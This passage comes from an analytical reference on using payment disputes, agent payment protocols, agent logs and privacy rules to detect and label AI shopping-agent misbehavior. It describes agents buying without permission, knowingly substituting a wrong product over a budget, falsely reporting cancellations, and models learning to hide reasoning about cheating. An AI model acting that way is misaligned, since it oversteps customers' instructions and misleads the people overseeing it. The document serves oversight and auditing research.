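| Card network | The payment, any agent flag and the reason code | The items and the instructions |
| Issuer | The customer's complaint | The agent log, and the order unless the merchant contests |
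| Customer | The product, and a memory of what they wanted | Most of the agent's steps |

An investigator with access to all of these records could try matching them by shop, time and amount. That would probably be enough to match a $31.43 Instacart charge to Fowler's egg order. But if a shop sold 500 identical $20 chargers to agents in an hour, only a shared identifier could show which conversation led to which charge. Three new payment protocols provide shared identifiers, but none links a charge all the way back to the conversation.

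### Google's signed mandates

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets authentication standards. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. Ordinary software, not an AI model, has to check each purchase against limits the customer approved.

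AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes how this works for a delegated purchase:

1. The agent turns the customer's request into two drafts. An open Checkout Mandate can list acceptable items and shops, and an open Payment Mandate can set limits such as a maximum price.
2. The customer reviews both on an approval screen that must not run on an AI model. Approval adds a digital signature, which would stop matching if anyone changed the text.
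3. When the agent finds a suitable item, the merchant sends it a signed copy of the cart, called `checkout_jwt`.
4. The agent signs a closed version of each mandate for that particular cart.
5. The merchant compares the cart with the open Checkout Mandate. The credential provider, which supplies the card details, compares the payment with the open Payment Mandate. Each must refuse a purchase that breaks a limit.
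6. The merchant and its payment processor issue signed receipts.

The closed checkout and payment mandates share an identifier. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines `checkout_hash` as a short code computed from the signed cart, and AP2's *Payment Mandate* uses the same code as its `transaction_id`. The receipts can also contain the shop's `order_id` and the card network's `network_confirmation_id`. An investigator could therefore start from the network's record of a disputed payment, find the payment receipt and its mandate, and use the shared code to find the cart and the order.

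A dispute can't yet be matched automatically to what the agent was told and what it did. The merchant or the agent can supply the Checkout Mandate, but AP2 doesn't specify how a bank should request it or how long anyone must keep it. Neither mandate has a field for the customer's own words or the agent's version, and the protocol is designed to keep conversations private. The agent stores its mandates and receipts, so its provider could link them to the log, but an outsider would have to ask the provider to do that.

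The customer's signature may also be weaker evidence than it sounds. In one version of the protocol, the customer signs with a credential from an independent issuer. In another, the agent's provider signs, and everyone else trusts it to have obtained the customer's consent. If a customer then denies approving anything, the provider's signature is only a claim of consent from the company whose agent is under suspicion.

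### Visa's signatures

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps shops recognize approved agents. The agent attaches a signature to its requests to a shop's website, and the shop checks it against a registered key. Lohe and Allen, in *Securing agentic commerce*, list the fields that their company, Cloudflare, checks on shops' behalf:

- `keyid` identifies the agent's key.
- `created` and `expires` set the period in which the signature is valid.
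- `nonce` is a one-time code that stops anyone from copying and reusing the request.
- `tag` shows whether the agent is browsing (`agent-browser-auth`) or paying (`agent-payer-auth`).

The signature also covers the website and the page. According to Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025), the agent can give the shop a reference to the customer's card account, which could help match the shop's web records to the payment.

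If Operator had used this protocol, Instacart's records could have shown when the agent switched from the browsing tag to the paying tag. That switch would be strong evidence of misbehavior if the customer had told the agent only to look. But the listed fields don't include the customer's instruction, and without it the switch looks like an ordinary purchase.

If a provider registered a new key for each version of its agent, shops could also count orders and complaints by version without asking the provider. Lohe and Allen's description doesn't require this, and providers may prefer to keep one key.

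### The Agentic Commerce Protocol's payment token

Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* describes a standard that Stripe, OpenAI and Meta created. When a customer buys through ChatGPT, OpenAI sends the card details and an "allowance" to the merchant's payment processor. The processor returns a token, which OpenAI passes to the merchant to complete the order.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* lists six required fields for the allowance. `merchant_id` limits the token to one shop, and `checkout_session_id` ties it to one checkout. `max_amount`, `currency` and `expires_at` limit the charge. `reason` currently has only one permitted value, `one_time`.

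`checkout_session_id` helps match a payment to a cart. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* uses the checkout total as the example value for `max_amount`, so that field may only show what the cart cost, not the customer's budget. If a customer set a $50 budget and the agent filled the cart with $80 of goods, the token could have an $80 limit and the payment would be within it.

The protocol also has a `metadata` field for extra labels. OpenAI could use it to store a reference to the conversation, which would connect the payment to the agent log without revealing what the customer wrote. The specification doesn't require this. It makes the merchant and its processor responsible for refunds and chargebacks, and neither has the conversation.

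### An $80 filter, record by record

Suppose a customer tells an agent, "Buy a filter for my Breeze 300, no more than $50." The agent pays $80 for a filter that fits a different air purifier. If it used AP2, the records might look like this. (The products and numbers are invented, and the mandates give amounts in cents.)

| Record | Contents | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer's complaint | "Wrong filter, and far too expensive" | Somebody made a mistake |
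| Network's payment record | $80, the shop's name, an agent flag | An agent took part |
| Shop's order | One F-20 filter, $80, delivered | The shop delivered what the agent ordered |
| Closed mandates | F-20, `payment_amount` of 8000 | The agent accepted this cart |
| Open mandates | F-20 acceptable, maximum of 10000 | The purchase was within the approved limits |
| Conversation | Breeze 300, no more than $50 | The mandates didn't match the request |
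| Rest of the agent log | The agent read that the Breeze 300 needs an F-30, which was out of stock | The agent may have knowingly substituted the wrong filter |

Without the last two rows, an investigator would probably conclude that the customer regretted the purchase. The agent had put the wrong filter and a $100 limit into the draft, and the customer approved it without noticing. All the later checks compared the purchase with that faulty draft, so they passed.

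The conversation is enough to label this as agent misbehavior, but only the rest of the log can help show whether the action was misaligned or came from a slip or missing information. Based on the log, the agent appears to have chosen the F-20 because the right filter was out of stock. If so, it put completing the order ahead of providing a filter that fits.

The mandates would be much more useful if the agent had copied the budget correctly. The open Payment Mandate would then have a maximum of 5000 cents, and the credential provider should refuse an $80 payment. If the payment went through anyway, comparing 8000 with 5000 would prove that it broke the limit, and nobody would have to read the conversation.

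When a purchase is refused, the agent also receives a receipt with an error code. These receipts could reveal attempts to overspend that never become disputes. However, the code `unresolved_constraint` is used both when the software can't confirm that a purchase is within the limits and when it doesn't recognize a limit, so some errors would be technical problems. AP2 also suggests that providers check purchases before the agent signs them. If that check stops a purchase, only the agent log would record the attempt.

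Mandates provide little evidence of poor choices within the limits. Suppose the open mandates correctly allowed an F-30 from either of two shops for up to $50, and the agent bought it from one for $49 when the other charged $31. Every check would pass, and the seller's copy might not show that the customer had allowed a second shop, because the agent reveals only the parts of a mandate that each company needs. The approval screen can also add decoy entries, so an outsider couldn't reliably count the hidden alternatives. AP2 acknowledges that its limits cap the harm from a bad choice but don't prevent it.

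Some wishes are also hard to put in a mandate. AP2 allows new kinds of limit, but each needs an exact procedure for checking it, which is easy to write for a delivery date but hard for "quiet" or "good value".

The spending limits in a mandate can also be ambiguous. The specification defines the maximum in a price range as a whole number of cents, but its example is 100.50. Its example of a total budget is 1000.00, which looks like dollars. A researcher labeling thousands of mandates automatically could mistake a $50 limit for 50 cents, or the reverse. To avoid this, they would need to check how each company had implemented the field.

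### Do the records settle whether the customer approved?

In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Fortune, August 2026), Aashis Luitel argues that accurate records may not be enough to match a dispute to what the agent was told and what it did. In his example, which resembles the case of Fowler's eggs, a customer asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The shop, the agent's provider and the payment service all have correct records, but nothing in them links the charge to the task.

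The shop may have accepted the order because the agent had an access token, a digital pass that lets it use the customer's account. The customer could have granted the token weeks earlier for a different task. Luitel wants the agent's provider to turn each new request into limits that other companies can enforce, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase", and to have the customer approve them before the agent starts. The companies would then check each action against those limits and keep records linked so that any later changes to them can be detected.

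AP2 already does part of this. An agent with no mandate for a shirt should be unable to buy one through the protocol, even if it still has access to the customer's account. But it could use a saved card at an ordinary checkout page. The lack of a mandate for that purchase would prove very little, because many legitimate agent orders would have no mandate either. There may be no mandate even when the customer approves the final cart, since according to AP2 a shop's normal checkout can often replace this step.

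Luitel's objection also applies to an old mandate that is still valid. Suppose that on Monday the customer approved a week-long mandate to buy the shirt, then on Tuesday told the agent only to check the price. If the agent bought the shirt using Monday's mandate, the signatures would be valid and the purchase would be within the limits. Only the conversation would show that the customer had changed the instruction. AP2 recommends making mandates expire as soon as the task allows, which would make this less likely.

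Mandates are still worth using because they exist before anyone has a reason to argue about the purchase. A customer can't later claim that a $100 limit was $50, and a merchant can't change the cart unnoticed. Software can check every purchase against its mandate, including undisputed ones, whereas reading conversations is slow and intrusive. For prices, shops, items and dates, a broken limit would be a far more reliable label than a reason code. A purchase within the limits should count as "no breach found", not as good behavior.

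US law may eventually require more. Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in July 2026. According to Fortune, the bill would generally require certain agents that act for users to keep real-time records of their actions, and would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify or develop standards for proving that a user had delegated authority. The bill doesn't expressly require records that link the agent, the shop and the payment service.

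### What agent providers should keep

Ezell and colleagues divide the evidence into what developers should put in an incident report and what they should keep in case investigators ask for it. A report should include non-sensitive parts of the log, the exact version of the model and the system around it, settings such as the random seed, and a description of the tools the agent used. Developers should keep the complete inputs and outputs of every component and a record of what changed in each version.

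They should also keep the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it, including the contents of a shopping cart. These records could show who added the $8 protection plan. The shop probably added it if it was in the cart before the agent reached the checkout, but if it appeared after the agent ticked a box, the agent added it.

A developer can't always get this information. OpenAI could record the state of Operator's browser because it ran the browser itself. When an agent works in the customer's own browser, the developer may have to ask the customer for details.

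The model's written reasoning may be the only record that suggests why the agent chose the F-20, but Ezell and colleagues warn that such reasoning doesn't always match how a model reached its decision. They also cite research in which models penalized for reasoning about cheating learned to hide it. Investigators should therefore compare the reasoning with what the agent did, especially across several similar purchases. Repeated substitutions of the wrong part when the right one is out of stock are stronger evidence than one sentence in a log.

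### Logs may disappear before the dispute arrives

Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Retention periods vary between companies and products, but 30 days would be too short for many disputes.

| Time since the purchase | What can happen |
|---|---|
| 30 days | A provider with a 30-day policy deletes the agent log |
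| About 90 days | The US deadline for a billing error passes, if the first statement came a month after the purchase |
| 120 days | The usual network deadline passes, and Visa's retention period for order confirmations may end |
| Up to 540 days | The latest deadline passes for some delayed deliveries |

Shops generally keep order records much longer, for taxes and returns, so evidence of a purchase will often outlast evidence of why the agent made it. If a customer complains after six weeks, the merchant could have complete records of the order when nobody can recover the original instruction.

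Ezell and colleagues suggest a default storage period for logs, which developers extend when an incident needs investigation. This can fail for card disputes because the bank, the network and the merchant don't have to tell the agent's provider about the dispute. The provider could delete the log on schedule without knowing that anyone needed it. Some business customers also have agreements under which the provider stores nothing by default.

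The paper's other suggestion would work better. Developers could keep logs longer whenever an agent can reach accounts that make purchases, even if nobody has reported a problem. If a dispute takes up to 120 days to arrive and the companies take several months to resolve it, keeping logs for a year would cover most purchases, though not all travel. To limit how many private conversations it stores, a provider could apply the longer period only to tasks in which the agent paid or tried to pay. That would still miss some failures, such as an agent falsely reporting that it cancelled a subscription, unless the provider included cancellations too.

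Banks could use their contracts to ask for the records needed to match a dispute to what the agent was told and did. FBT Gibbons advises banks that sponsor merchants or payment companies to agree on which logs each party must preserve. It also advises them to seek audit rights over AI providers, which generally don't have to validate their models to the same standard as banks.

A simpler improvement would be for banks to ask for a conversation ID on their dispute forms. Customers who report a problem to OpenAI can include this ID, which lets the company find the log. Banks could use it to link a complaint to the agent's actions without any payment protocol, even when the agent had used an ordinary checkout page, provided the log still existed and the provider was willing and legally able to share it.

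## What do privacy and confidentiality rules allow?

A bank can generally study its own dispute records to learn why AI agents buy the wrong things. Matching those records with a provider's agent logs or giving them to outside researchers takes more legal work. None of the main rules bans safety research, but most set conditions on sharing.

| Rule | Who has to follow it | Study inside the company | Sharing with researchers |
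|---|---|---|---|
| Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (US) | Banks, and companies that receive customer data from them | Banks can do it; recipients may face limits | Needs consent, a chance to opt out or another exception, unless the data don't identify customers |
| General Data Protection Regulation (EU) | Almost any company that handles personal data | Needs a legal basis and safeguards | Needs the same, and so does the recipient |
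| PCI DSS | Companies that handle card numbers | Allowed if they protect the numbers | Allowed, most easily without the numbers |
| Card network contracts | Banks, processors and merchants | Usually allowed | May need the network's permission |

### Banks in the US

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act is the main US law on bank customers' privacy, and Regulation P applies it to banks. eCFR's *Privacy of Consumer Financial Information (Regulation P)* includes credit and debit card purchases in the protected information. The regulation mainly restricts disclosure to unaffiliated companies, so it leaves a bank fairly free to analyze its own disputes.

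Before sharing customers' disputes, a bank normally has to notify the customers and let them opt out. The CFPB's *§ 1016.15 Other exceptions to notice and opt out requirements* lists exceptions for sharing with customers' consent, preventing fraud or unauthorized transactions, and resolving disputes, but none for research. A bank could argue that finding out why agents buy without permission helps prevent unauthorized transactions. That argument would be weaker if the recipient wanted to use the disputes to train a new agent.

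CFPB's *§ 1016.11 Limits on redisclosure and reuse of information* also restricts the recipient. If a bank sends a dispute to an agent's provider to resolve it, the provider may use the information only for that purpose. It could investigate the wrong filter and refund the customer, but it is doubtful whether it could add the case to a training set. A researcher who receives disputes after customers have had a chance to opt out has more freedom to use them, but can pass them on only where the bank could lawfully have done so. That would make it hard to publish the collection for others to check.

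Regulation P doesn't protect aggregate information or "blind data" without identifiers such as names, addresses and account numbers, so a bank could probably share a list of shops, dates, amounts and reason codes. A shop isn't a financial institution merely because it accepts cards, and an agent's provider probably isn't one either. The records that shops and providers hold therefore mostly fall under state privacy laws and the promises in their privacy policies.

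### Research under European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when a company analyzes personal data itself, as well as when it shares the data. Companies can normally use personal data only for the purpose they collected it for, and banks collect dispute records to decide who pays.

Researchers have more freedom to reuse personal data. In April, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, issued draft guidance on this. Its *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) presume that scientific research is compatible with the purpose for which the data was originally collected. The bank still needs a legal basis, but it can often rely on the one it already had. Commercial research can qualify if it is genuinely scientific. A provider that follows a proper research protocol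 would have a better case for qualifying than one whose engineers search logs for bugs, though the engineers might not need the research rules.

The draft also lets researchers keep data for longer than the original purpose required, which could help with agent logs that providers would otherwise delete before anyone files a dispute. Researchers must use anonymous data where that is enough. Otherwise, they must replace direct identifiers with codes where possible.

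Some purchase records need more protection because they reveal a customer's health, religion or sexual orientation. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines can be health data even when the medicines need no prescription. Researchers generally need explicit consent or a specific law to use such data. If an agent bought the wrong allergy medicine, the dispute would therefore be harder to study than if it had bought the wrong air filter, although the mistake could be much more dangerous.

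Whether data count as anonymous can depend on who has them. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), also a draft, take this approach. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), a law firm summary, connects it to a ruling by the Court of Justice. Suppose a bank replaces customers' names with codes and keeps the key. The disputes are still personal data for the bank, but they could be anonymous for a university that has no realistic way to identify anyone. If the university also obtained the agent logs containing delivery addresses, the disputes would probably become personal data there too.

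The European Commission wanted to write a similar test into the GDPR. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported in June that the latest compromise text among EU governments had dropped it. According to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital rights group EDRi, an earlier text had also dropped changes to the definition of scientific research. For now, companies that want to share data about disputes will have to rely on the court's ruling and the regulators' guidance.

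### Card numbers and contracts

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) protects card numbers. Companies that accept or process cards agree to follow it, though it isn't a statute. They have to make stored card numbers unreadable, and a shop can't keep the three-digit security code once the bank has approved the payment. Researchers studying agents don't need either, so they can leave both out. The standard could matter for agent logs, because a customer might type a card number into the conversation.

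Card networks, banks and merchants also have confidentiality clauses in their contracts. The terms vary and some aren't public, so a bank, for example, would have to check whether it can disclose evidence that a merchant sent it. A network that supported the research could waive its own clause, but not a privacy law.

### Four purchases can identify a customer

Removing names might satisfy US rules without hiding who the customers are. De Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues (2015), in *Unique in the shopping mall*, studied three months of card records from 1.1 million people at 10,000 shops. The records had no names or account numbers, only the shop, day and price of each purchase and which purchases were made by the same person.

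The researchers picked a few purchases at random from each person's record and checked whether anyone else had been to the same shops on the same days. Four purchases were enough to single out 90% of people. Knowing the approximate prices too raised the risk of re-identification by 22% on average. In their example, someone searching the data knows that Scott went to a certain bakery on September 23 and a certain restaurant the next day. If only one record matches, the searcher can see all of Scott's other purchases.

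Making the records less precise gave only limited protection. The researchers grouped shops into clusters of 350, dates into 15-day periods and prices into wide bands. They could then single out fewer than 15% of people from four known purchases, but more than 80% from ten.

*How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization* (2018), a rebuttal, argues that someone unique in a sample may not be unique in the whole population. An attacker also needs another source that links the purchases to a name. The rebuttal recommends k-anonymity, which alters records until each person's identifying details match those of at least k − 1 others. De Montjoye and colleagues had concluded that making such data coarser probably isn't enough to anonymize it, and they published a response to the criticism.

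The critics are right that a stranger couldn't necessarily name 90% of the people in the data. But an employer or former partner may already know someone's name and a few of their purchases, and might use these to find the rest of that person's records. K-anonymity can also remove details that researchers need. If it replaces exact prices with wide bands, they can't tell whether an agent went over a $50 limit.

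One dispute reveals less about a customer than three months of purchases do, but it can still be easy to recognize if the customer has talked about the purchase. Fowler published the shop and the exact total for his eggs, so if he had disputed the charge, anyone could have looked for $31.43 at Instacart in a list of disputes with the names removed.

### What agent logs reveal

Agent logs usually contain much more information than card records do. Where a bank might see a $14 payment to a supermarket, the log might show that the customer asked for unscented detergent because her daughter has eczema, and that the spare key is under a flowerpot. If the agent has access to email, its log could also include messages from other people, who have not consented to the logging.

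Deleting all personal details from the logs would protect people, but some of those details are evidence. If an agent bought scented detergent for a customer whose daughter has eczema, the eczema helps show how serious the mistake was. Someone has to decide what to remove from each log, and with thousands of logs, either people do this slowly or another AI model does it.

### How the CFPB removed personal details

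The CFPB had a similar problem when it published customers' accounts of their complaints. It published an account only if the customer ticked a box to allow it. CFPB's *Publication of Consumer Response Complaint Narratives* (2023) describes how software then removed personal information, a staff member read the account and removed anything the software had missed, and another program checked the result. Customers could withdraw their consent later, but the CFPB couldn't recall copies that people had already downloaded. It also warned customers that somebody might still identify them.

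The CFPB's *Narrative Scrubbing Standard* (2015) lists what the agency removed, including names, ages, medical conditions, places smaller than a state, and dates except the year. The agency also rounded amounts, so $53.45 became $53, and removed the names of businesses not directly connected to the company the complaint was about.

These rules would remove useful details from complaints about agents. If a customer complained about how a bank handled an agent's purchase, the published version would probably leave out the shop's name and perhaps the agent's. Rounding dollar amounts could also hide that an order went 40 cents over a $50 limit.

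Asking for consent also reduces the number of cases researchers can see. Cobalt Intelligence's *CFPB pulls 3M complaint narratives*, a newsletter for lenders, reports 3,840,115 published narratives among 17.2 million complaints, or about 22%. Some of the rest were missing for reasons other than refusal, because the CFPB also left out duplicates and narratives that weren't in English. If researchers could see a random 22% of disputes over agents, and a rare failure had caused five of them, they would have a 29% chance of seeing none of the five (0.78⁵).

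### Keeping the records inside, or using a third party

Legally, the easiest arrangement is for each company to study its own records and publish only totals. But in a disputed purchase, the bank has the complaint and the provider has the log, so neither can tell much about what the agent did wrong. Outsiders would also have to trust the company's labels, and Dai and colleagues warn that a company evaluating its own system might define the scope too narrowly.

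A trusted third party could instead collect disputes from banks and logs from providers, match them, and let approved researchers study them on its own computers. NASA plays a similar role for pilots' reports. In the US, customers' consent would be the most straightforward basis for this. A bank could ask on its dispute form for permission to obtain the agent's log and share it, along with the dispute record, for research. Customers who have just lost money on a wrong purchase have some reason to agree.

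This arrangement is best for studying rare failures because researchers can read individual cases. It would miss customers who refuse and logs that the provider has already deleted. The third party would also be an obvious target for hackers, since it would hold both the payment records and the private conversations of everyone who agreed.

### Adding noise to published counts

Even totals can reveal something about one person. Suppose a bank reports that 12 customers in a small town disputed agent purchases and that 11 of them were under 60. Anyone who knows the town's only older customer with a shopping agent can work out that he filed a dispute.

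Differential privacy reduces this risk by adding random noise to the counts. It limits how much any one record can affect what the bank publishes. Take two sets of disputes, D and D′, that are identical except that one has an extra dispute. For any set of possible results S, the method has to satisfy:

P(result in S | D) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S | D′)

The same must be true with D and D′ swapped. A smaller ε gives more privacy and requires more noise. A common method is to draw the noise from a Laplace distribution centered on zero with a scale of 1/ε. If ε is 0.5, the scale is 2, and adding or removing one dispute can make any result at most 1.65 times as likely. The noise is between −6 and 6 about 95% of the time.

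| True number of disputes | Published number, 95% of the time |
|---|---|
| 900 | 894 to 906 |
| 60 | 54 to 66 |
| 3 | −3 to 9 |
| 0 | −6 to 6 |

The noise makes almost no difference to a count of 900 wrong items, but it makes a count of three cases of an agent hiding a failure hard to distinguish from zero. It would also create false alarms. If noisy counts were published for 50 agents and 20 kinds of complaint, and all 1,000 true counts were zero, about 25 of the noisy counts would be above 6. Adding up several months of counts would help because the noise partly cancels out, but by then the provider may have replaced the agent. If one customer can file several disputes, protecting that customer requires more noise.

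### Summaries written by AI

*Clio* (2024) describes Anthropic's system of the same name, which uses AI models to find patterns in how people use AI assistants, without employees having to read millions of conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) explains the system's privacy protections. An AI model extracts information from each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out personal details. The system groups similar conversations and discards small groups, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations. An AI model then checks each group's summary for anything that might identify someone.

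A provider could adapt such a system to check whether a shopping agent had gone beyond its instructions. It would cover conversations that nobody complained about, so it might detect an agent that often falsely reports cancelling subscriptions. But the AI model can only compare the agent's report with the log. If the log doesn't show whether the cancellation worked, the model may classify a convincing false report as a success.

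Discarding small groups would also remove the rarest failures. If a provider used the system on 900 conversations that had led to complaints, spread evenly over 20 kinds of problem, each group would have 45 conversations. A minimum group size of 50 would discard all of them. A provider could lower the minimum for its own staff and keep the higher one for anything it published.

The summaries aren't completely private either. *CLIOPATRA* shows that an attacker can extract private information from them despite Clio's protections. Unlike differential privacy, telling an AI model to omit personal details doesn't guarantee a limit on how much private information gets through.

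### Why companies may refuse

Many companies will be reluctant to share complaint data even when the law allows it. If a provider publishes its agent's mistakes, reporters and customers' lawyers can use them against it, and a competitor that publishes nothing may seem safer. Complaints can also cost a company money. Cobalt Intelligence cites a 2025 study which found that banks lost uninsured deposits after receiving complaints and responded by raising deposit rates.

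When the CFPB stopped publishing customers' written accounts of their complaints in August, its stated reasons included companies' reputations but not customers' privacy. Pluta (2026), in *I Led the Team That Built the CFPB's Complaint Database*, argues that the decision protects companies rather than consumers. He notes that the CFPB published an account only after the company had confirmed that the person was a customer, and that companies could publish a response beside it. Jacobs (2026), in *The Federal Agency That’s Supposed to Protect Consumers Just Made Another Business-Friendly Move*, recalls using the accounts many times as a reporter to find larger problems. Companies that released complaints about their AI agents could reasonably expect reporters to use them the same way.

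Some of their other concerns are easier to address. Competitors can learn what a shop sells from dispute records, and thieves can learn which security checks an agent fails from its logs. A third party could keep those details from the public and still let researchers see them.

Providers' concern about their reputations is harder to address, because the provider that looks hardest for mistakes will probably find the most. Regulators could remove the advantage of keeping quiet by requiring every large provider to publish the same counts, along with its number of agent purchases. If sharing stays voluntary, the companies with the fewest complaints will be the most likely to take part, and their records will make agents look more reliable than they are.

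## Could the records become a labeled collection for testing or training agents?

A research group might have a bank's disputes over agent purchases, the matching agent logs and permission to use both. To create labels, someone would still have to read each case and decide whether the agent misbehaved, why, and how much harm it did.

### From disputes to labels

The work could go in this order:

1. Find the agent purchases. The card network's flag identifies some, and the provider's logs can identify others, such as purchases at ordinary checkout pages.
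2. Match each purchase to its agent log, and count the purchases whose log the provider has deleted. Many of those will be late complaints, so dropping them without a count could make travel bookings look better than they are.
3. Mix the disputed purchases with a random sample of undisputed ones.
4. Give each case to two trained reviewers who work separately. From the log and the order alone, they record whether the agent misbehaved, the likely cause and the severity, which depends on the amount, whether the customer could undo the purchase and whether anyone else lost out.
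5. Show the reviewers the customer's complaint, if there is one, and let them change their labels. Keep both versions.
6. Measure how often the reviewers agreed, and have a third person settle the rest.

The reviewers should never see the reason code or who won the dispute. A reviewer who knows that the bank refunded the customer will be inclined to conclude that the agent made a mistake, and the label will then partly reflect the outcome of the dispute.

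Reviewers do need to see the complaint eventually. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) compared AI models' revisions of chatbot answers with and without the user's feedback. In real conversations where only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem, an AI judge that hadn't seen the feedback preferred that revision in 34% of cases for a larger model and 54% for a smaller one. A reviewer who never reads "this doesn't fit my purifier" could similarly approve the wrong filter.

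Complaints can also mislead reviewers. In the same study, an AI model judged only 47.9% of users' feedback relevant to everyone who might ask the same question. Some of the rest was personal, as when a user asked for a pasta recipe and later added that it should be vegan. Comparing reviewers' labels from before and after they read the complaint would show how much it swayed them.

An apology from the agent is weak evidence too. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. Every version that had been through the later stages, which turn a raw model into an assistant, sometimes dropped its answer when the user objected. If a customer writes "I never asked for that" and the agent apologizes for exceeding its instructions, the reviewer still has to check what the customer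 asked for.

### How well do reviewers agree?

People can agree quite well on whether an agent's action served its user. Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *When Actions Go Off-Task*, had three people independently label 2,264 steps taken by agents that operate a computer. Agreement was 0.84 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two reviewers. (The study calls an action misaligned even if an attack or a slip caused it, so its term is closer to what this reference calls misbehavior.)

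Agreement on finer categories takes more work. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), agreement started at only 0.3 to 0.4, largely because of borderline cases and different readings of the detailed failure types. Three experts in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) needed five rounds of labeling and revising their categories to reach 0.85 on a sample of 50 agent runs. The researchers were still less confident in labels that required judging the agent's thinking than in those they could check against a file.

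Reviewers of purchase records could easily label whether an agent broke a $50 limit. It would be much harder for them to label whether the agent put completing the order ahead of what the customer wanted, which is the kind of label that identifies a misaligned action. A collection should therefore publish the reviewers' agreement separately for each label, because the average could be high even if agreement was poor on the label that matters most to alignment researchers.

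AI models can do some of the reading. For *Failure as a Process* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for coding agents' runs, and two people read each complete run and decided the final labels. Their agreement was 0.78 to 0.94, though the draft may have influenced both of them. Relying more on AI models saves more time but leaves more cases unsettled. In *ReCast* (2026), three models voted on the step where each of 1,496 failed runs first went wrong. All the valid votes agreed in 766 cases and two of three agreed in 346, which left 384 for people to review. In *BenchTrace* (2026), two models' agreement on the type of failure was only 0.64 for web shopping and 0.43 for planning group travel.

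### A million purchases

Suppose agents make 1,000,000 purchases and exceed their instructions in 3,000 of them. Customers dispute 20% of those 3,000. They also dispute 0.5% of the other purchases for unrelated reasons. (All these rates are made up.)

| | Customer disputes it | Customer doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent exceeded its instructions | 600 | 2,400 | 3,000 |
| Agent didn't | 4,985 | 992,015 | 997,000 |
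| Total | 5,585 | 994,415 | 1,000,000 |

Only 10.7% of the disputes are true cases. Labeling every undisputed purchase as good behavior would be right 99.8% of the time, but it would mislabel 2,400 true cases, four times as many as there are among the disputes.

The researchers don't know any of this at the start. They review 500 randomly chosen disputes and find 54 true cases, which gives a 95% interval of about 8% to 14%, or roughly 470 to 770 true cases among all 5,585 disputes. But the review covers only disputes, so it can't show whether customers left 240 cases undisputed or 24,000.

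To find out, the researchers have to review undisputed purchases, where only about one in 400 is a true case. If they reviewed 500, they would have a 30% chance of finding none. If they reviewed 5,000, they would find about 12, which would suggest that customers left between 1,200 and 4,200 cases undisputed and that the reporting rate is between an eighth and a third. Even this rough estimate would take each reviewer more than 800 hours, at ten minutes per purchase.

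An automated screen would help, though less than its test scores suggest. Ning and colleagues built a detector called DeAction. Running on GPT-5.1 Thinking, it caught 76.8% of the misaligned steps in their collection, and 89.9% of the steps it flagged were misaligned. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 7% of the acceptable steps. Few of its flags were wrong because almost half the steps in the collection were misaligned. With the same error rates on the million purchases, it would flag about 70,000, and only 3% of those would be true cases.

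If the same detector were applied only to the disputes, about 58% of its flags would be correct, because disputes contain a higher share of true cases. A newer model would presumably raise fewer false alarms, but combining the detector with the disputes would still work better than using either alone.

### Learning from positive and unlabeled data

If the reviewers read all the disputes, they will have 600 confirmed cases and almost a million purchases that nobody has checked. Medical records have the same gap, since they list the diseases that doctors have diagnosed but not the ones a patient doesn't have. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, survey methods for training a classifier on such data. Let x be the recorded details of a purchase. Let y be 1 if the agent misbehaved, and let s be 1 if reviewers have confirmed it. Three quantities matter:

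- The class prior, α = P(y = 1), is the share of all purchases in which the agent misbehaved, here 0.3%.
- The label frequency, c = P(s = 1 | y = 1), is the share of true cases that have a label, here 20%.
- The propensity score, e(x) = P(s = 1 | y = 1, x), is the chance that a true case with details x has a label.

The share of purchases with a label is α × c, or 0.06%. The researchers can measure this share directly, so if they learn either α or c, they can calculate the other.

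The simplest methods assume that labels are "selected completely at random", which means that e(x) equals c for every true case. A purchase gets a label only if it is a true case, and then with probability c, so:

P(s = 1 | x) = c × P(y = 1 | x)

The researchers can therefore train an ordinary classifier to tell confirmed cases from all other purchases, and divide the probabilities it outputs by c. If it gives a purchase a 10% chance of being a confirmed case, the chance that the agent misbehaved is 10% / 0.2 = 50%. The classifier will rank purchases in the right order even if the researchers don't know c. The method also assumes that every label is correct, so it would fail on raw disputes, most of which aren't true cases.

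*Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) calls this assumption unlikely to hold in many situations, and it clearly wouldn't hold for complaints. In the earlier invented example, the reporting rate was 4% for an unwanted $8 plan and 32% for a duplicate $900 laptop. If half the purchases of each kind were true cases, the classifier would give each plan a 2% chance of being a confirmed case and each laptop a 16% chance. Dividing both by the average reporting rate of 18% gives 11% and 89%, but the right answer for both is 50%.

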